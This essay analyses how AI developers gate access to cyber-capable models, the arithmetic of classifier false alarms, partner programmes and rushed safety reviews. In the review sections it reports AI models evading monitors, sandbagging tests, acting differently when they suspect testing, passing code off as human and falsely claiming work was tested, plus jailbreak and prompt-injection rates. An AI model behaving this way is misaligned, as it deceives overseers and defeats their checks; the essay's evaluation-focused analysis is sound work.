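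Anthropic also requires protection against account theft, since an attacker who takes over an approved account gains its permissions. Red-team applicants must confirm that they use phishing-resistant logins and company-controlled devices, and that they run background checks on staff.

Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the scheme to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who holds an account. The comparison is useful, but US law makes banks liable for what malicious customers do with the money, whereas Anthropic wrote the scheme's rules itself and can change them when it likes.

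That discretion matters to the firms that apply, because a refused firm may lose business to an approved one. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, in an industry where access to models is now a competitive advantage. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists grounds on which Anthropic may refuse an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These reasons are all sensible, but applying them requires judgement.

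Companies that don't qualify can still get some of the benefit through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and is available to any customer on the Claude Enterprise plan. Its scans have run on Mythos since 21 August 2026. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Claude Security customers choose a repository (a project's store of code) and get back a list of findings with suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack.

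This is a cleverer way to divide access than sorting people, because it restricts the model's output. But it depends on customers scanning their own code. Much of the world's software is open source, so an attacker who wants a list of unrepaired flaws could copy that software into a repository and scan it. A security firm that wants to sell its own scanner built on Mythos also needs separate approval from Anthropic for each product, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt directly. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but it is deciding what its competitors in security software can sell.

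### Astra: defenders first, then by plan

OpenAI had restricted a model to vetted security workers before it launched GPT-6 Astra. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and that the model refuses less security work than the ordinary version. A blogger at bubbles.town who enrolled in that programme and applied to Anthropic's calls the two similar.

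Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework, which means it can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reserved those capabilities for a small set of trusted defenders and sold everyone else a version without them.

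On 3 September only the cybersecurity customers in Daybreak could use the model. Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on launch day, filled the replies to OpenAI staff's posts with complaints. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he hoped people would have Astra by the weekend but couldn't promise it. As compensation, OpenAI offered usage resets, which refill a subscriber's allowance, so the company gives up computing time instead of cash.

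The wait was short. Hall (2026) notes in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business and Pro customers began to get Astra the day after launch, with Plus to follow, as at earlier launches. By 7 September, Astra had reached all the main paid plans.

The complaints arose because OpenAI had let its highest-paying subscribers come to expect access first, and then put them behind a group it had chosen for security reasons. Someone who pays $200 a month has a fair grievance if nobody warned them. A developer that may one day need to give vetted users access first should avoid selling first access as part of a plan, or at least mention the exception before launch day.

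The order of access probably did little for safety. The defenders' head start over the last paying subscribers was about four days, while Glasswing's members had a model of this class for nine weeks before Fable opened to the public. Four days is enough to notice that a model is behaving very badly but not to repair much software. The gap between Pro and Plus was three days at most, too short for OpenAI to learn much about how the risk from $20 subscribers compares with the risk from $100 ones. The protection came from blocking the dangerous capabilities for ordinary users, and it would have been much the same if everyone had got access at once.

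Subscribers also faced volume limits. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gives OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT Work and Codex. A Plus subscriber could send roughly 5 to 45 messages every five hours when working locally, and a subscriber to the $100 Pro plan could send 25 to 225. The $200 plan allowed 100 to 900, which was 20 times as many as Plus for ten times the price. In ordinary chat, the $200 plan included 200 Astra messages a week, the $100 plan included 50 to split between Astra and an older model, and Plus included no Astra messages.

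These caps look like a way of rationing computing capacity. They do slow down someone who wants to run thousands of attacks, but they rise with price, so whoever pays most gets the most capacity. Digital Trends also reports that Plus users could buy more once they ran out. Anthropic rationed Fable 5 in a similar way. It included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity, while customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day.

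OpenAI excluded people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, from Astra and didn't say whether they would ever get it. Free users never received GPT-5.6 Sol either, though about a month after its launch OpenAI gave them a lighter model called Luna. The cost of serving so many people who pay nothing is enough to explain why free users were left out. Safety is a poor explanation, because OpenAI also sold Astra through its API, where a free user could get access by paying for tokens.

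### Why most alarms are false

Both companies' designs depend on classifiers to pick out a few dangerous requests among a great many ordinary ones. This is hard even for a good classifier, as an example with invented numbers shows.

If 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them while flagging 5% of all sessions, it flags 50,000 sessions, of which 49,905 are harmless. It interrupts about 525 harmless sessions for every harmful one it stops. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is 0.19%.

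The classifier correctly passes 95% of harmless sessions, but there are 10,000 times as many harmless sessions as harmful ones, so its false alarms far outnumber the attacks it catches. A developer can accept this if a missed attack would be terrible and a false alarm only means an answer from an older model. The same classifier would be intolerable if a false alarm locked the user's account. The best argument for Anthropic's fallback is that it limits the harm each false alarm does to the user.

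The Hacker News (2026) points out that Anthropic's "under 5% of sessions" counts every fallback, including correct ones, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. In the invented example, nearly all fallbacks are false alarms, so the true rate is close to that limit. In reality, distillation may be common enough to put the true rate noticeably below it, since Help Net Security reports Anthropic as saying that distillation takes place on an industrial scale.

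An average also doesn't show which users get interrupted. Fallbacks depend on the kind of work, so a person who repairs security flaws for a living may see several a day, while a novelist may never see one. If they instead occurred at random in 5% of sessions, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one.

### What "55% fewer blocks" can mean

If flagged sessions in the invented example fell by 55%, as reported for Fable 5.2, they would drop from 50,000 to 22,500. Anthropic could have built a better classifier that catches the same 95 harmful sessions but flags fewer harmless ones. It could also have made the old classifier less sensitive, which might mean catching only 60 of the harmful sessions.

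| | Sessions flagged | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50,000 | 95 | 5 | 49,905 | 0.19% |
| Better classifier | 22,500 | 95 | 5 | 22,405 | 0.42% |
| Less sensitive classifier | 22,500 | 60 | 40 | 22,440 | 0.27% |

The less sensitive classifier lets through eight times as many harmful sessions, a difference of 35 in a million, but customers notice the same improvement. Precision rises in both cases, so proving that it rose wouldn't show that the classifier still catches as many harmful sessions. In this example, precision falls only if the classifier catches fewer than 43 of the 100 harmful sessions.

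The number of blocks could also fall for other reasons. Anthropic could decide that some kinds of request were never dangerous enough to block, and stop looking for them. The mix of users could also change, because Anthropic opened the three-tier programme in October and security professionals who move to Mythos no longer send their borderline requests to Fable. Unless both versions of Fable received the same requests, some of the fall may be unrelated to the classifier.

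According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. That is the right claim to make, but a count of blocks can't support it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi describes the new cyber safeguards as similar to those on Claude Opus 5.5. He also finds that the model's scores on general harmlessness tests slipped somewhat, though not enough to worry him. Those tests cover much more than hacking and biology, so they are weak evidence about the classifiers either way.

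The most direct check would be to send the same harmful requests to both versions and compare how many each one catches. The people who tune the classifier shouldn't have seen the requests, which should include jailbreaks as well as plain questions. A hundred requests would be enough to reveal a drop from 95% to 60%, but reliably telling 95% from 90% would take closer to a thousand. Anthropic could also repeat its search for universal jailbreaks, with equally skilled testers, and publish how long each version resisted them.

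Reviewers may have to read many real sessions to find a harmful one. If the less sensitive classifier lets through 27,500 sessions that the old one would have flagged, and 35 of them are harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random has a 28% chance of finding no harmful ones. Reading about 3,000 would reduce that chance to 2%. Reading real traffic is still worth doing because real attackers try things that test writers don't think of.

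Outsiders can measure how often a safety classifier blocks harmless requests more easily than how often it misses harmful ones. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the pseudonymous author seconds0 put harmless exam questions to Fable 5 to find out how many its classifier would block, using Opus 4.8 as a comparison. seconds0 warned that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. To measure the misses, a member of the public would have to send Anthropic many requests for help with cyberattacks, and would probably lose their account.

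That leaves testers who have the developer's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model underneath Fable 5.2 before its release. Such tests can show how dangerous the model would be without classifiers. To find out whether giving customers the 55% weakened protection, an independent tester has to attack both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 with the classifiers switched on, and publish both results.

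## Choosing early-access partners

A developer may give partners early access so that they can find the model's faults, protect their own systems before attackers have anything similar, or help sell the model by praising it. Each purpose calls for different arrangements.

| Role | How to choose | Contract terms | Freedom to criticise | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Skill at finding faults, and no stake in the launch | Payment and future access don't depend on the findings | Can publish bad results after a fixed delay for repairs | Ends before the release decision, with room to fix and retest |
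| Defender | How many people rely on its systems, and how fast it can repair them | Use only on systems it has permission to test, by named staff | Can warn anyone at risk, and can say if the model wasted its time | Long enough to repair most of the serious flaws it finds |
| Reference customer | How closely its work resembles other buyers' work | Ordinary commercial terms, with any discount made public | Can decline to be quoted, or describe what went wrong | Long enough to use the model in real work |

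An organisation that has two of these roles can have a conflict of interest. A company that tests a model while building a product on it loses money if its findings delay the launch. It also wants early access to the next model, and the developer decides who gets that access. Both give the company a reason to review the model gently, even if the developer never threatens it.

### What early users of GPT-4 found

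OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 alongside organisations that had already built on it, including the payments company Stripe, the bank Morgan Stanley and Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. All of them were good publicity, and Be My Eyes was also a useful tester. It had nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people try a GPT-4 tool that describes photographs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), one of them reported that the tool had confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. These users couldn't check the menu themselves, as a sighted tester would have done. Be My Eyes warned them not to rely on the tool for prescriptions or for crossing the street.

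OpenAI also gave early versions of GPT-4 to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, 2023). Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, looked at how someone might use the model in a cyberattack on military systems. She told the Financial Times (2023) that she hadn't expected "quite such a detailed how-to". She and other testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing.

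Stripe had no reason to ask GPT-4 about attacking a military network, as Kahn did. A developer that relies on its launch partners for testing will learn a lot about ordinary errors but very little about misuse.

Safety findings matter more when the partner can act on them. In August 2025 Microsoft was preparing to sell xAI's Grok 4 on its cloud. After its testers reported "ugly" safety findings, Microsoft opened the model to selected customers in a private preview instead of launching it fully, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which cites The Verge. Microsoft gave up some sales, but it avoided offering a model with reported safety problems to all its cloud customers.

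### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded the Mythos 5 model it launched in June, and said it didn't plan to make the preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve participants: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

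Anthropic gave partners the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. They could use it for authorised break-in tests as well as reading code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, about $2 million each if 50 organisations shared them equally. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Mythos 5 cost in June. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

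Some companies on the list have more than one role. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are obvious defenders because they run systems that much of the internet depends on. They also resell Anthropic's models and supply its computing, and Google makes a rival model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. Their shares were among those that fell between 5% and 11% in March, when news of Mythos leaked and investors worried that AI would replace such products, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Both companies probably benefited from being seen as part of the scheme.

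Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, where Anthropic presented their findings. Their accounts may be accurate, but a buyer should treat a cloud company's praise for a model it sells as a reference, not a test result.

At first, the contracts stopped partners from sharing their findings. Anthropic said partners had asked for confidentiality, which is plausible, since few companies want to publicize their weaknesses. But a flaw in one company's software often exists in another's. Gizmodo reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should restrict anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. On 18 May Anthropic said it was revising the terms (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Partners could now share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source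 maintainers and the media, and could say publicly that they belonged to the scheme, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*.

Lydia Zhang, the president of a security company, thought Anthropic was more likely responding to the launch of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) quotes her, along with others who thought the change simply made sense. The new terms let partners warn a rival about a software flaw, but a tester also needs permission to say that the model is overrated.

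On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them by a clearer rule this time: a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also to get the model, according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Confidentially Submitted IPO Documents*.

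In the same announcement Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers. The safeguards may have been nearly finished, or Anthropic may have changed its mind about how strong they needed to be. The new partners had at most a week with the model before the public got a restricted version. Their head start over attackers should have lasted longer, because Fable blocked hacking requests and Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months to build comparable models. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its verification programme for security work.

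### How many flaws were real, and how many got repaired

On 22 May, Anthropic published an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them.

These are the partners' own counts, and Anthropic didn't say how many flaws they had confirmed or repaired in total. It argued that publishing details would put users at risk until repairs were widely installed. This is a good reason to withhold where the flaws are, but it doesn't explain why the number of repairs should be secret.

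Anthropic published far more about a separate effort, its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as Mythos had estimated. At the same rate, about 6,200 of 10,000 flaws would be serious, though partners checking their own code may have discarded weak findings before counting.

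Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard gives later figures for the open-source work, covering all levels of severity and other Claude models as well as Mythos.

| Open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models flagged | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
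| Repaired | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May they had repaired 75 of 530 serious ones, or one in seven. Anthropic said this was partly because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

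Garrity (2026) checked the records after nearly five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Eighteen of the flaws had already been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs when its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he isn't neutral either, but anyone can check his arithmetic against the ledger.

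His figures also help explain the low repair rate. Anthropic had reported only about 2,560 flaws when he looked, so roughly half of the November total had been reported within the previous three months. More repairs should follow. If the share repaired is still one in eight next spring, the timing of the reports won't explain much of it.

Repair speed also determines how much a head start is worth. Suppose a partner finds 500 serious flaws and can repair 20 a week (both numbers are invented). In the nine weeks between the April launch and Fable's release, it repairs 180 and has a list of 320 known flaws left to guard. Scanning faster only makes the list longer. A developer choosing defenders should therefore ask how many engineers each one will assign to repairs, and may do more good by paying for engineers than by giving away tokens.

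### Mozilla as a partner

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has published the most useful account of working with Anthropic, though it isn't among the twelve named organisations. The two began with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and its April release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

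Anthropic compares the 271 flaws found with Mythos to the 22 found with Opus 4.6 and credits Mythos with the more than tenfold increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and Mozilla's own methods, which had improved greatly in the meantime. Mozilla built software that makes the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which weeds out guesses, and ran many copies at once on different files. Measuring how much of the increase came from Mythos would require running Opus 4.6 through the same system for the same time.

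Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox has several layers of defence, and an attacker usually has to break through more than one to take over someone's computer, so even a high-severity flaw may not be enough on its own. Mythos repeatedly tried one route out of the browser's sandbox, which confines code from websites, and failed because Mozilla had already closed that route after years of bug reports. Mozilla said in an April post, *The zero-days are numbered*, that it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

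Firefox shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. An organisation with two part-time maintainers could get the same list of flaws and be unable to fix many of them.

Mozilla has served as a defender, a tester and an advertisement, sometimes through the same person. Brian Grinstead, an engineer who co-wrote Mozilla's detailed account, later called Mythos 5.2 "astonishingly good" in a quotation included in Help Net Security's launch coverage. He also said that the new model had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. There is good reason to believe him, and his endorsement is more useful than a slogan, because Mozilla has published so much evidence, including a sample of the actual bug reports and an explanation of why its totals don't seem to add up.

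### Risk, computing capacity or publicity

Anthropic said it limited Mythos because nobody could yet prevent its misuse, and there is decent evidence for the danger. In one test, Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did it 181 times. These figures come from Anthropic, but the developer Simon Willison checked one of its other claims, about a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. He found the fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was as old as Anthropic said. Willison (2026) acknowledges in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thinks the caution is justified, even though it left him without access.

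Limited computing capacity could also have kept the programme small. Anthropic was already short of it, and the high price of Mythos Preview suggests that the model was expensive to run. The shortage probably ruled out a launch to everyone in April, but it doesn't explain the ban on general release or the choice of partners. A company that only wanted to ration a scarce product would sell it to the highest bidder, and Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of it.

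Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's main competitor, which soon had a restricted security model of its own, so his remark is weak evidence by itself. Fortune (2026) wrote that the stance was unusual for a company preparing to sell shares and might pay off in the long run. By June the model's capabilities had attracted new business customers, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic confidentially filed papers for a share sale on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and widened Glasswing the next day.

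A company can profit from a decision it would have made anyway, so none of this settles the motive. All three explanations are probably partly true. A more useful question is whether publicity changed the terms, for instance by bringing in a famous company ahead of a less famous one with more people depending on its code. That is easier to judge from the June rule, which includes an estimate of how many people an attack could affect, than from the April list.

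### The organisations left out

Jacob Warner, an IT director at Xcape, told Security Boulevard that keeping findings among "an elite tier of tech firms" had created an untenable imbalance. His complaint is strongest where partners compete with companies that lack access, as security companies do.

The argument for choosing big firms is that their repairs reach everyone who uses their software. If Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone, a small business in Leeds benefits even if it has never heard of Glasswing. This argument is stronger for operating systems, browsers and open-source libraries than for a bank's internal systems, where most of the benefit goes to the bank and its customers.

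Organizations without early access could still search for flaws with publicly available models. Mozilla found many serious flaws this way, and says a team that builds its system around one of these models can easily switch to a better one. Anthropic also offered qualifying customers the tools its partners had used. These options helped organizations without security staff much less, and David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

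### How partner access fails

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported that they were a handful of people in a private online chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They kept using the model but did not attempt cyberattacks, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems.

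If Bloomberg's account is right, checking the partners more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the weak point was a supplier. Lindner estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies had access, which he thought made a leak nearly inevitable. He concluded that China must already have the model, but this is a guess.

Arithmetic supports his more modest point. Suppose 50 organisations each give 100 people access, and each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one person does so is 39%. With 200 organisations it is 86%. The inputs are invented, and the real risk varies a great deal from person to person. A developer that quadruples its programme needs to limit the number of users at each partner and watch for outsiders, assuming that some will get in.

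Partners can also ignore the rules. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review models before release. According to Madhyamam, an Indian outlet relaying a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the New Yorker published. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

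Fortune (2023) found that people in India had run into the chatbot's bad behaviour months before February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. According to Semafor, a Microsoft executive first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. The early users had found the problem, as a developer would hope, but nobody acted on it. A joint board can't review a test it doesn't know about, and complaints protect people only if they reach someone who can act on them.

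### Questions to put to a partner programme

- Is each partner there to test, to defend itself or to be quoted, and did safety staff or sales staff choose it?
- What would a partner lose if it reported a serious fault the week before launch? If the answer includes access to the next model, somebody else should test as well.
- Can a partner publish an unfavourable result without the developer's consent, and has any partner done so?
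- Will testing finish before the developer announces a release date?
- How many flaws a week can each defender repair, and what happens to the rest when its head start ends?
- Who is allowed to warn an outsider about a flaw, and how quickly?
- Could an organisation that nobody invited apply under a published rule?
- How many individuals can use the model, including suppliers' staff, and how long would it take the developer to notice one who shouldn't?
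- If a partner deploys the model without clearance, who can switch it off, and who has to tell the board?
- Do the published results say how many flaws somebody confirmed and repaired, or only how many the model found?

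## Fitting the safety review to a launch date

A launch date is a commitment to people outside the company. Partners build towards it, cloud companies plan around it, and subscribers complain when it slips. The safety review has to finish by that date, but much of it can't start until the model is nearly complete. If training finishes late, the review gets less time unless the company postpones the launch.

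### What a review contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers most of what a developer can test. Capability tests measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, such as attacking a network or helping to design a virus. In misuse tests, testers try to get the same help with the safeguards on. Other tests look at the model's own conduct, including harmful actions nobody asked for. Anthropic recorded Claude trying to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review, and claiming to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't.

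Outside evaluators also run tests. For Fable and Mythos, they included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. The developer then fixes the problems found in all the testing and tests the fixed version.

Most of these steps have to happen in order. The capability results determine which safeguards the company's framework requires, so nobody can finish testing the safeguards until those results are in. Outside testers need a model close to the final one. The retest has to wait for the last repair, and if the retest exposes a new fault, the developer has to repair and test again.

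Money can speed up some of this. Automated tests finish sooner on more computers, and a developer can write questions and hire graders before the model exists. But nobody knows how long a repair will take until they understand the fault, and skilled attackers need time to try ideas and think of better ones when those fail. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A testing slot that was long enough for an older model may now end before the attackers find an attack that works.

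Suppose the developer of M, the hypothetical model from earlier, allows six weeks between the end of training and the launch. It plans one week of capability tests, one week to build safeguards that match the results, two weeks of attacks by staff and outsiders, one week of repairs and one week of retesting. Training then ends two weeks late, but the launch date doesn't change. If every stage keeps its planned length, the attacks end on launch day, leaving no time for repairs. The team will probably shorten every stage, start attacking an unfinished version, and hope that the results still apply to the final one.

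Even the original plan allowed for only one round of repairs. If each retest has a 50% chance of exposing another serious fault (a made-up figure), M will be ready on time in half of cases. Two more weeks would allow a second round and raise that to 75%, though real faults don't arrive so regularly. Whoever announces the launch date before the attacks begin in effect decides the number of repair rounds.

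A developer can recover some time in the launch schedule by testing earlier. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began requiring its most capable models to pass tests of their conduct before staff could use them widely, and added a period of restricted internal use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may therefore catch a model that exceeds its instructions well before launch. It also retries old jailbreaks on the new model, which is quick but only catches the return of known faults.

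### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers give M 300 tasks and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million sessions at that rate |
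|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A million sessions is a small number for a popular chatbot. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users opened one session a week, it would handle a million sessions in under nine minutes.

The bound is an upper limit, and M's real failure rate might be zero. But a model that fails once in 1,000 sessions would still get through 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. If an earlier launch date cuts the trials from 3,000 to 1,500, the bound doubles, but the testers' summary for the chief executive still says that they found no failures. Unless the summary also gives the number of trials, the chief executive can't tell from it that the earlier date weakened the evidence.

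A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. With 3,000 trials, the bound rises from about 1,000 failures per million sessions to about 1,600. A team that is short of time therefore has a reason to dismiss one bad result as a glitch in the test.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, a condition real reviews rarely meet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the monitor that watches the company's coding agents. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour, and it caught the misbehaviour in 97.6% of the runs. Because the 210 results came from only 21 incidents, the repeats provide little evidence of how the monitor would handle a new one. Even if the monitor had caught all 21, the test would only have ruled out a miss rate above about 13%.

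The tests also have to resemble real use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model and had GPT-5.5 write the last reply. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns might break its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. OpenAI warns that such estimates can be significantly biased, partly because what people ask changes over time.

Attackers make the mismatch worse, because they pick the requests most likely to succeed and keep trying. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at one kind of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to take control of an agent. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts.

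The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the grader catches. In borderline cases, only 69% of the ratings from OpenAI's monitor were at the severity level that staff mainly review. If a grader catches 69% of failures, the bound after 3,000 trials with no detected failures is about 0.145% instead of 0.1%.

The hardest thing to check is whether a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Doubling the number of trials wouldn't solve either problem. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI expanded its system card to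 acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The same arithmetic applies to hours of attack. People spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one (see the section on access tiers). If successes come at a steady random rate, the upper bound after 1,000 hours without one is three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A hundred people could put in 1,000 hours in one long working day. More skilled attackers might need fewer hours to succeed, as AISI's early progress suggests.

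### Reports of rushed reviews

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers then fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees, to meet a date set by the company's leaders. The evaluations were OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, and one of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

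OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The two sides agree that the testers had a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they objected to the company treating the tests as an afterthought.

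The testing team had prepared for a tight schedule by holding rehearsals, booking human evaluators in several cities, and agreeing a fallback with executives in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This is a good way to keep a launch date, because a bad result doesn't mean cancelling. But the fallback works only if someone studies the results before the launch, and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to study them.

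In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 but by then sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

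Both may be right. Automation can cut the time needed to run a fixed set of questions from a month to a day, but it doesn't give human testers more time to attack the model. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, since that model was a bigger step than most later releases. A more useful figure would be the number of expert hours OpenAI spent attacking each model, including the final version.

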